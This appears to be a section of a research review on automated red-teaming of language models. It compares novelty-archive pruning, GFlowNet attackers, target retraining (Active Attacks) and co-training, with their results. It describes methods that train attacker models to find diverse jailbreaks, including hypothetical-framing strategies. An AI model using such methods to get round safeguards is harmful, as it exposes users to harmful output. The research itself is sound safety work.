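Merging duplicates does not change rewards based on the single nearest neighbour. Under the mean rule, it removes most of the penalty for repetition, so an attack written 90 times earns almost as much as a new one. The same happens with 16 neighbours, because 15 of them are now unrelated attacks. A designer who merges duplicates therefore needs to use a single neighbour or store a count with each merged entry, so that an entry with a count of 90 weighs as much as 90 copies.

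### Refusing entries

An admission threshold, like the one in novelty search, keeps near-duplicates out of the archive. Some reinforcement learning methods also use one, including the exploration method in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018), which judges novelty by how many steps separate two observations. According to *A Short Survey On Memory Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), this method stores an observation only if its bonus is large enough.

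A refused attack leaves the archive unchanged, so it earns the same novelty reward the next time. That reward is at most the threshold with a single neighbour, but it can be substantial with 16. For example, if an attack has a similarity of 0.2 to all 16 of its old neighbours and the threshold is 0.3, each stored copy lowers the attack's novelty by 0.05, so the archive admits ten copies and refuses the rest. The attack then keeps earning 0.3 indefinitely, although storing six more copies would have reduced its novelty to zero.

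The right threshold is hard to find because the archive's size depends strongly on it. If the embeddings have an intrinsic dimension of 20, halving a threshold on cosine distance makes room for about 1,000 times as many attacks. Wang and colleagues point out that a threshold that is too high keeps out good attacks and one that is too low lets in near-copies.

Some searches adjust the threshold as they run. In *A Substrate-Independent Framework to Characterise Reservoir Computers* (2018), Dale, Miller and colleagues used novelty search to map the range of behaviour of unconventional computing systems. Every 200 generations, their algorithm raised the threshold by 20% if more than ten behaviours had entered the archive and lowered it by 5% if none had. Their runs lasted 2,000 generations, so even ten reductions in a row would have left the threshold at 60% of its starting value. Such a slow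 adjustment can control how fast an archive grows, but it cannot respond quickly if an attacker gets stuck.

### Choosing entries at random

A system can also store a random share of the attacks. Like comparing against a random sample, this hardly affects mean novelty but makes nearest-neighbour novelty unreliable for rare attacks. If the archive stores 1% of attacks, an attack written once before has a 99% chance of being absent and so counting as completely new the second time. An attack written 500 times has only a 0.7% chance of being absent.

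Random replacement works in a similar way. Once the memory in *Episodic Curiosity* is full, each new observation replaces a randomly chosen old one. In an archive of 10,000 attacks with batches of 256, a single entry would have about an even chance of surviving for 27 batches. If the archive held 100 copies of an attack that the attacker then stopped writing, the last copy would typically disappear after about 194 batches. Random replacement therefore restores the novelty of briefly explored attacks much sooner than that of heavily repeated ones, which is useful if the attacker left a kind of attack before exploring its variations.

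### Keeping one representative per cluster

Another way to save space is to group entries into clusters and keep only each cluster's centre and member count. RECODE, an exploration method from *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023), does this with a fixed number of clusters. When an observation is far enough from the existing centres, RECODE may start a new cluster for it and remove one with few members. It also reduces every count slightly at each step, because both the learner's behaviour and the embeddings change during training.

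The counts preserve the penalty for repetition that simple merging loses, and as they decay, attacks slowly regain novelty. Suppose an attack earns $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is its cluster's count, and the system reduces counts by 1% per batch. A count of 100 falls to 50 after 69 batches without new members, which raises the reward from 0.10 to 0.14. Deleting the cluster would make the attack count as new immediately. RECODE does delete small clusters, so rare attacks can regain their novelty suddenly.

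Clustering can also group two attacks that exploit different faults, so that finding the first reduces the reward for finding the second.

### Sliding windows and cycling

A sliding window keeps only the most recent attacks, such as the last ten batches in the version of curiosity-driven red teaming that Beutel and colleagues used as a baseline. The window limits memory and computation, and it discards obsolete entries without having to identify them. If the target changes every ten batches, for example, the window contains only attacks on the old version just after a change and only attacks on the new version ten batches later.

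The drawback is that an attacker can earn novelty rewards by cycling through old tactics. Suppose it knows five tactics, A to E, and uses each in turn for three batches, returning to A in batch 16. By then it has spent twelve batches on other tactics, but the window covers only the last ten, so A counts as new again. The table gives the novelty of A on its return, assuming that all attacks within a tactic are identical and that different tactics have a similarity of 0.

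| Batch | Mean, ten-batch window | Mean, whole archive | Nearest neighbour, ten-batch window | Nearest neighbour, whole archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |

With the window, the attacker can repeat this cycle for the rest of training and earn the same rewards each time without discovering anything new. Keeping the whole archive prevents this only under the nearest-neighbour rule, because an even mix of the five tactics keeps earning about 0.8 under the mean rule.

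An attacker that cycles through $n$ tactics, spending $b$ batches on each, returns to a tactic after $(n-1)\,b$ batches on the others. The tactic counts as new if that gap is at least as long as the window. With four tactics instead of five, the gap is nine batches, so one batch of A remains in the window and keeps A's nearest-neighbour novelty at zero. A 13-batch window would stop the five-tactic cycle under that rule, but the attacker could get around it by learning a sixth tactic.

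Cycling does not always do much harm. Dale and colleagues report that Lehman and Stanley tried removing the oldest behaviours from a novelty search archive and often found little loss of exploration, despite some backtracking. An attacker that returns to an old tactic may also find variations it missed, or a weakness that retraining has introduced in the target. Beutel and colleagues did not report results for other window lengths, so it is unclear whether the window made the attacks from their curiosity-driven attacker more uniform.

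### Clearing the archive after each episode

A system can empty its archive at regular intervals instead of removing entries one at a time. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) does this for a program that plays video games, clearing its memory at the start of each episode, which is one attempt at the game. The reset is meant to prevent detachment by giving the program a reason to return to familiar places.

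Within an episode, the reward falls quickly with repetition. For an observation with embedding $x$, it is

$$r_{\text{episodic}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}_k} K(x, x_i)} + c}, \qquad K(x, x_i) = \frac{\epsilon}{d^2(x, x_i)/d_m^2 + \epsilon}$$

The sum covers the $k$ nearest neighbours in the memory, $d$ is Euclidean distance, and $\epsilon$ and $c$ are both 0.001. The function $K$ is 1 for an exact copy and close to 0 for a distant observation, so the sum approximates the number of earlier visits. With ten neighbours at a typical distance, the reward is about 9.9. It falls to about 1 if one of the ten is an exact copy, and to 0.5 if four are.

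The quantity $d_m^2$ is a running average of the squared distance to the $k$-th neighbour. Dividing by it corrects for drift in scale. If all distances halve as the space fills up, $d^2/d_m^2$ and the reward return to their earlier values once the running average has adjusted.

A memory that starts empty cannot distinguish a place the program has visited in a thousand episodes from one it has never seen. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues therefore multiply the episodic reward by a factor that changes slowly over the whole of training:

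$$r = r_{\text{episodic}} \cdot \min\{\max\{\alpha, 1\},\, 5\}$$

The factor $\alpha$ is calculated from the error of a neural network trained to predict the output of a second network, whose random weights never change. This error is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks as similar ones recur. The factor is 1 when the error is average or below, and 3 when it is two standard deviations above average. It can multiply the episodic reward by up to five but never lowers it, so a familiar place yields its full episodic reward again in the next episode. As training continues, the factor's influence fades and the episodic reward remains.

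The program also receives its latest novelty reward as an input and has a memory of the current episode, which makes the changing reward easier to predict. It learns several policies at once, each with a different weight on novelty, including a weight of zero. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues report a mean score of 8,400 on *Pitfall!*, a game in which no earlier program had scored above zero without demonstrations or hand-made features. This result reflects the whole design, so it does not show how much clearing the memory contributed.

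A lifelong factor might also suit Beutel and colleagues' multi-step attacker, whose memory covers only the current conversation. An unfamiliar attack could then earn up to five times as much reward as one familiar from earlier conversations, but the attacker could still return to old attacks.

### Replacing the archive with a neural network

Prediction error can also replace the archive entirely. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2021), in *BR-NS*, tried this in novelty search. Their method uses two small networks that each turn a description of behaviour $b$ into a vector. One, $\xi^*$, has fixed random weights, and the other, $\xi_1$, learns to copy its output. The novelty of a behaviour is the squared difference between the two outputs:

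$$\mathcal{M}(b) = \|\xi^*(b) - \xi_1(b)\|^2$$

After each generation, the algorithm trains $\xi_1$ on the behaviours it has just seen and then discards them. The computation needed to measure novelty therefore stays constant, however long the search runs. There are no entries to prune, but the network may forget old behaviours. If later training changes its output for an old behaviour, that behaviour counts as novel again.

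To measure cycling, the researchers rescore old populations as the search continues. Let $Q(i,j)$ be the average novelty of the population from generation $i$ according to the novelty measure at a later generation $j$. Their first statistic compares later scores with the original one:

$$\eta(i) = \mathbb{E}_{j>i}\left[\frac{Q(i,j)}{Q(i,i)}\right]$$

The first statistic should be below 1, since familiar behaviour ought to become less novel. The second statistic, $\kappa$, counts the generations after the old population's novelty reaches its minimum in which that novelty exceeds the minimum by more than a set margin.

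The average ratio and $\kappa$ can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a population's novelty starts at 1.0 and later measures 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The average ratio is 0.5, which looks good, even though the old behaviour has become almost completely novel again. With a margin of 0.2, $\kappa$ is 2, because two later scores exceed 0.4.

In a simple maze, BR-NS and a search with an archive of up to 10,000 entries both covered the whole space over 20 runs, and neither showed cycling. BR-NS was slightly slower to reach full coverage and tended to jump between distant places, while the search with an archive expanded outwards.

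The second test used a simulated four-legged robot in a larger maze. Sixteen points along the robot's path described its behaviour, which gave 32 numbers instead of two. The researchers compared BR-NS with archives of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 entries. With all three archives, the novelty of old populations fell and then rose, sometimes above its original level. The average ratio was still below 1, but $\kappa$ was high. Larger archives had less cycling, and BR-NS had the least. BR-NS calculated novelty in about a quarter of the time the largest archive took, and about the same time as the smallest.

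Less cycling did not clearly improve exploration. Every version solved the task within the first hundred generations, and the largest archive had slightly better coverage than BR-NS. These results come from only three runs per method.

The cycling measure would be easy to apply to red teaming because it needs only the stored attacks and the archive from each point in training. Zheng and colleagues already rescore attacks against the final archive to measure diversity. Rescoring them against each intermediate archive would show whether old attacks had regained their novelty, without querying the target again.

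### Why returning can be useful

A year later, in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, the same researchers (Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux, 2022) questioned whether the archive's main purpose is to stop the search from returning to areas it has already visited. They argue that backtracking is often desirable, because the search may reach some behaviours only through a rare change to a solution in one of those areas. In their view, a key benefit of the archive is that it corrects biases in exploration, partly by encouraging the search to return.

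They demonstrate this with a spiral of 15 turns on a flat surface. The search starts at one point and has to cover the whole curve, but two biases push it outwards. The first comes from the mutations, which change the angle along the spiral. The same change in angle moves a solution about twice as far along the curve at twice the distance from the centre. The second comes from measuring novelty by straight-line distance. Near the centre, points on neighbouring turns are close in a straight line even if they are far apart along the curve, so they get low novelty scores.

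Without an archive, the search covered the whole spiral only when the researchers removed both biases, by measuring distance along the curve and using mutations that moved solutions equally far at every point on the spiral. With both biases in place, an unlimited archive also led to full coverage. The population first moved outwards and filled the archive with outer points. This made the inner points relatively novel, so the population moved back towards the centre. It kept swinging in and out, by smaller and smaller amounts.

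Archives of 50, 100 and 200 entries failed because they could not hold enough outer points to drive the population fully back. The search succeeded consistently only with more than 1,000 entries, even though its population was only 30. An archive that is too small can therefore fail in two opposite ways. It may lose its record of old areas and reward the search for circling through them, or it may lose its record of crowded areas and never push the search towards neglected ones.

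A grid archive like the one in MAP-Elites did not cover the spiral within 1,000 generations, even when the search could choose parents from the grid. Coverage improved greatly when the search favoured parents whose recent offspring had landed in empty cells.

The spiral is a deliberately simple case, with only one path between any two points. Salehi and colleagues acknowledge that a space with more dimensions usually offers many. But attackers have biases too. A language model writes some kinds of text far more often than others, and an embedding model may place two attacks close together even though they exploit different faults. An archive of common attacks pushes the attacker towards neglected ones, and pruning too many common attacks weakens that push.

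### Evidence from red teaming

No published red-teaming study appears to compare pruning rules for a novelty archive while keeping everything else the same. Zheng and colleagues, for example, do not vary the size of the archive in their main ablations.

Recent work on attack memories mostly concerns reuse. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes a system that records all its attempts and looks up similar cases when it plans a new attack. *RedTWIZ* (2025) organises strategies as a tree and removes branches whose success rate falls below a threshold, though a removed pattern can return later as a new branch. In *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that the success rate against one target fell from 93% to 82% without their rules for retiring and restoring entries. They did not test different capacities or thresholds.

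These results do not apply to novelty rewards. Removing weak entries from a memory built for reuse saves effort because the attacker is more likely to repeat what that memory contains. A novelty archive discourages the attacker from repeating its entries, so removing the weak ones rewards it for trying failed attacks again. That could help after the target changes, but it would mostly waste attempts against a fixed target.

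The same buffer can supply training examples and serve as the archive for measuring novelty. In the version of curiosity-driven red teaming that *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) uses as a baseline, the attacker earns a reward for diversity among the samples in its replay buffer. Any rule for removing samples from that buffer therefore changes both the examples available for training and the reward.

Wang and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, testing two ways of limiting a replay buffer. The usual buffer rejects attacks too similar to stored ones, in wording or in embedding, and drops the weakest attack when full. Their alternative is QDRT's archive, in which each cell has its own limit. Under the usual rule, attacks with a toxicity score of 0.9 in an easy category can push out every attack scoring 0.6 in a difficult one.

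In the experiment, several attackers were trained at once against three small targets, with five runs for each method. Adding the separate limits raised both the share of cells filled and the QD score. But the coverage measure used the same categories as the buffer, which favours the separate limits. The buffer also supplied only training examples, so the experiment does not show how either rule would affect a novelty reward.

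## Alternatives: proportional sampling and retraining the target

Designers can also seek varied attacks without putting an archive into the reward. One approach trains the attacker to produce each attack with probability proportional to its reward. Another retrains the target during the run so that old attacks stop earning reward.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, gave the attacker a goal other than maximising its reward. An attack with twice the reward of another should appear twice as often, and attacks with equal rewards should appear equally often. They trained the attacker as a generative flow network (GFlowNet), with the reward

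$$R(x) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\log p(\text{toxic}\mid x,y)\big]\Big)\cdot \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

The first factor rises with the judge's probability that the target's reply $y$ is toxic. The second is the reference model's probability of the attack $x$, so it favours natural text. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how sharply each factor separates good attacks from bad ones. The formula does not depend on earlier attacks, so the reward does not change over time while the target and judge stay fixed.

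The attacker should write each attack with probability $R(x)/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of the rewards of all possible texts. Nobody can calculate that sum, so training learns an estimate of it while minimising the trajectory balance loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \big(\log Z + \log \pi(x) - \log R(x)\big)^2$$

Suppose attacks A and B have equal rewards and should each make up 20% of the output, but the attacker writes A 40% of the time and B 10%. With an accurate $Z$, the expression in brackets is 0.69 for A and −0.69 for B, so training makes A rarer and B more common. GRPO would instead widen the gap between A and B.

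The loss is also valid for texts that the current attacker did not write. Lee and colleagues therefore train the attacker on a mix of new attacks, some sampled at higher or lower temperatures, and old ones from a replay buffer. This keeps the attacker able to produce kinds of attack that it might otherwise stop producing.

The ideal attacker is much the same as the one Korbak and Perez derived for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so GFlowNet training mainly changes how the attacker reaches that ideal.

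In practice, the result depended heavily on $\beta$. When Lee and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 1, the attacker lost much of either its variety or its success. They therefore added a second stage, which collects the first-stage attacks that score above set thresholds for toxicity and naturalness and trains a fresh copy of the attacker to imitate them, weighting each equally. The collection is an archive of successes, but the attacker learns to reproduce its entries instead of avoiding them. With Llama-2-7b-chat as the target, the first stage took nearly 42 hours and the second about two.

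The second stage raised the success rate against Gemma-2b-it, a small model with safety training, from 12% to 85%. REINFORCE reached 98%, but its attacks were almost identical to each other. They never worked against nine of ten other models, whereas the two-stage attacker's prompts succeeded 23% to 77% of the time. Curiosity-driven red teaming found no successful attacks on Gemma-2b-it, which may be partly due to its fixed reward weights.

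### Why the attacks still concentrate

Later studies found that GFlowNet attackers also settle on a few easy modes. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) includes six sample prompts from a GFlowNet attacker, all seeking private information about people. The embeddings of such attackers' prompts could still be fairly far apart on average, so the paper introduced categorical distance. This measure sorts attacks into 11 hazard categories and a non-toxic one, then takes the share of pairs whose members fall into different categories.

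*Stable-GFlowNet* reports a count of distinct attacks among 1,024 samples, grouping together attacks with similar embeddings. The target was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

| Attacker | Success rate | Distinct successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 92% | 3 |
| PPO with a novelty reward | 37% | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 94% | 18 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66% | 33 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 |

Part of the explanation is that sampling in proportion to reward favors attacks with higher rewards. Yun and colleagues use a reward that contains $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the toxicity score and $\beta$ is 0.1. Even a perfectly trained attacker would therefore write an attack that scores 0.9 about 55 times as often as an equally natural one that scores 0.5.

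The reference model's probability also narrows the range of attacks. In an ablation, *Stable-GFlowNet* replaced that factor with a simple fluency threshold, and the number of distinct attacks rose from 14 to 67.

They also blame errors in the estimate of $Z$. If the estimate is too low, an attack can look too rare when it is already common. Their remedy is to compare two attacks at a time, so that $Z$ cancels:

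$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(x_1)}{\pi(x_2)} - \log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right)^2$$

The new loss raised the count from 67 to 108. Filtering out pairs with nearly equal rewards, whose differences may be noise, raised it to 121. In this test, changing the reward multiplied the count by nearly five, compared with less than two for the new loss and the filter together.

### Active Attacks

Yun and colleagues keep the GFlowNet attacker but change the target. The procedure has four steps:

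1. Train the attacker for 1,000 steps and save every attack that scores above a toxicity threshold.
2. Have the target write refusals to all the saved attacks, then fine-tune it to give those refusals.
3. Reset the attacker to its starting weights and clear its replay buffer.
4. Repeat against the retrained target, keeping the saved attacks.

Clearing the buffer matters because its scores apply to the old target, as do obsolete entries in a novelty archive. After five rounds, Yun and colleagues train a final attacker to imitate the attacks saved across all five.

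Retraining the target changes the success reward between rounds. An attack that scored 0.9 in one round may score close to zero in the next because the target has learned to refuse it. Retraining thus replaces the archive as the way to make old attacks less rewarding. An archive also lowers the reward for attacks with similar embeddings, while retraining lowers it for whatever else the target now refuses.

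Those refusals can extend to prompts very different from the ones used in training. In the published samples from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the REINFORCE attacker's prompts were nearly identical and all concerned gaining access to computer networks. The GFlowNet samples all concerned privacy. Training the target to refuse the REINFORCE attacker's prompts still raised its defence rate (the share of attacks that fail) against GFlowNet attacks from 9% to 88%. An archive of the REINFORCE prompts would probably have reduced the novelty of the privacy attacks only slightly.

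To compare the methods, Yun and colleagues trained separate copies of each target on 1,024 attacks from each method, then tested every copy against every method's attacks. The table shows defence rates averaged over four targets of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and three runs per method.

| Attacks used to train the target | All six methods' attacks | GFlowNet attacks | Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
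| None | 39.6% | 3.5% | 11.3% |
| Attacker prompted with examples | 52.3% | 19.0% | 17.3% |
| Attacker fine-tuned on examples | 55.8% | 25.6% | 23.3% |
| REINFORCE | 81.5% | 62.9% | 45.0% |
| PPO with a novelty reward | 82.9% | 60.8% | 51.5% |
| GFlowNet | 91.0% | 97.9% | 71.9% |
| Active Attacks | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |

The averages in the second column make every method look better than it is, because the attacks from the two example-based attackers failed about 98% of the time even against untrained targets. The last two columns show the differences between methods more clearly. In the first row, 89% of the prompts from Active Attacks worked on the original targets, so retraining had not led the attacker to faults that existed only in the retrained versions.

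The best-known figures in *Active Attacks* come from a single target, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. After the target was trained on GFlowNet attacks, 31.28% of the prompts from Active Attacks still succeeded against it. After it was trained on Active Attacks, 0.07% of the GFlowNet prompts did. In the abstract of its ICML 2026 version, *Active Attacks* describes this as an improvement from 0.07% to 31.28%, or more than 400 times. But each figure measures one method's attacks against a target trained on the other's, so neither is a baseline for the other. The ratio is also unstable, because 0.07% is only about two attacks in 3,000 and the 31.28% had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points across runs. Averaged over the four targets, the rates are 28.1% for Active Attacks prompts and 0.24% for GFlowNet prompts.

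Retraining the target added 1 hour 18 minutes (5.76%) to about 22.5 hours of attacker training. Diversity rose each round until it levelled off after five.

A high defence rate can also mean that the target refuses too much. The fine-tuning examples were all refusals. Yun and colleagues ran six general tests afterwards, on subjects such as science and arithmetic, but these do not measure whether the target still answers harmless requests that resemble attacks. Indiscriminate refusals would also hamper the search, because they could block attacks that would otherwise reveal remaining faults.

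Yun and colleagues do not report an ablation that retrains the target without resetting the attacker, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the reset.

### Co-training without resets

In co-training, the attacker and the target both keep learning, and neither restarts from scratch. Bullwinkel and colleagues did this with GRPO in a June 2026 paper. They first trained the attacker against a fixed target, then alternated between training the two models for up to 500 steps. They rewarded the target for resisting attacks and for answering harmless requests well.

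Co-training with the larger of two attackers cut the success rate of harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard benchmark, from 18.8% to 4.7%. Against DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts found online, the rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the attacker's narrow range of attacks did not prepare the target for these older prompts.

Their evidence for that narrow range is somewhat indirect. All their published diversity measurements come from attackers trained alone against a fixed GPT-4.1. They report an average distance of 0.30 between attacks on the same request but give no figure for the untrained attacker, so the size of the decline is unknown. Besides the entropy bonus, they tested a method that rebalances GRPO's updates to keep entropy steady. It barely changed the average distance or the success rate, and the attacker kept using the same fictional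 framings.

Tava set out to reproduce this paper's finding in the three-run study of November 2026. The attacker, Qwen2.5-14B, was rewarded only for success. In each of 12 rounds, the attacker was updated twice, and then the target, Phi-4-mini, was trained to prefer refusals to its own harmful answers.

Tava measured Attack Diversity Retention (ADR), which compares the trained attacker with its untrained self. At each checkpoint, the attacker writes eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. Let $d_b$ be the average cosine distance between the valid attacks for request $b$. Then

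$$\text{ADR} = \frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{trained})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{untrained})}$$

An ADR of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as before training, and 0.75 means a quarter of the spread is lost. Tava's criterion for reduced diversity required the whole 95% confidence interval to lie below 0.75, as well as higher attack success and several quality checks. The table shows the ADR at the three planned checks and the success rate of the first attack on each request against the original target.

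| Run | ADR, round 4 | ADR, round 8 | ADR, round 12 | Success before training | Success at round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 4% | 85% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0% | 58% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0% | 77% |

In runs 1 and 2, diversity rose before it fell. In run 1, the ADR reached 1.41 after the first attacker update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In run 2, it reached 1.66 after the second update. In run 3, it stayed near 1 at first and then declined. A researcher who ran only a short experiment could therefore have concluded that training made the attacks more varied.

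When training stops also affects the result. Tava ended training partly for budget reasons, but decided after seeing that all three confidence intervals had fallen below 0.75. The ADR fluctuates, and in run 1 it had risen from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates, so stopping at a low point can exaggerate the decline. The final check used new samples, but 47% to 74% of their texts also appeared at the preceding checkpoint. The stated intervals are therefore probably too favourable to the criterion, although even their upper ends, at about 0.70, are far below 1.

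Length accounts for some of the decline. The attacks grew to between 1.2 and 2.1 times their original length, and longer attacks tended to lie closer together even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final ADRs were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Their intervals reached above 0.75 but stayed below 1.

The ADR is also a poor measure of the mix of strategies. Runs 1 and 3 had nearly the same ADR, but by the last update, 79% of the successful attacks in run 1 used hypothetical framing, which presents a request as fiction or a thought experiment. In run 3, the share was 32%, and three other strategies also had substantial shares. These shares are only approximate because they come from automatic labels based on the same embeddings.

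### What might explain the contrast

Retraining the target went with broader attacks in one study and narrower attacks in another. The designs differ in many ways.

| | Yun and colleagues | Bullwinkel and colleagues | Tava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's training | GFlowNet | GRPO with several rewards | GRPO with a success reward |
| Training between target updates | 1,000 steps | 10 steps | Two updates of up to 64 steps |
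| Target's training | Refusals to all saved attacks | Rewards for safety and helpfulness | Up to 64 successful attacks and 32 harmless requests per round |
| Attacker after a target update | Reset | Keeps its weights | Keeps its weights |

The strength of the target's updates may matter most, because old attacks keep working against a target that learns slowly. In Tava's runs, the attacker's success against the current target rose from a median of 4% in the first three updates to 40% in the last three. The target was learning too slowly to put much pressure on the attacker to change. The harmless requests in the target's training may also have kept its refusals from spreading as widely as in Active Attacks. Tava's other 2026 study found a similar pattern, with attacks that resembled an earlier success keeping their advantage even after the target had learned from them.

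Resetting the attacker matters if it has almost stopped writing alternatives. When the attack it relies on most fails, it has few other successes to learn from, whereas a fresh copy starts with the original variety of attacks. But resets can weaken the attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when both models started without prior training, the target dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new attacks. Active Attacks reduces this risk by restarting from a model already fine-tuned on known attack prompts and training it for 1,000 steps against a fixed target.

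The training objective could also contribute, since GRPO reinforces an existing lead and trajectory balance corrects it. But when Yun and colleagues also added target retraining and resets to REINFORCE and to PPO with a novelty reward, both attackers became stronger in cross-attack tests. The schedule can therefore help without a GFlowNet, although those tests measured success against retrained targets, not the variety of attacks.

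The results may also conflict less than they appear to, because the studies measured different things. Yun and colleagues pooled attacks from five successive attackers, so each could have concentrated on a different mode while the pool remained varied. Tava sampled one attacker at a time, gave it each harmful request, and measured the spread among attacks on that request. The attackers in Active Attacks chose their own subjects. An attacker could therefore cover more hazard categories and still approach each request the same way.
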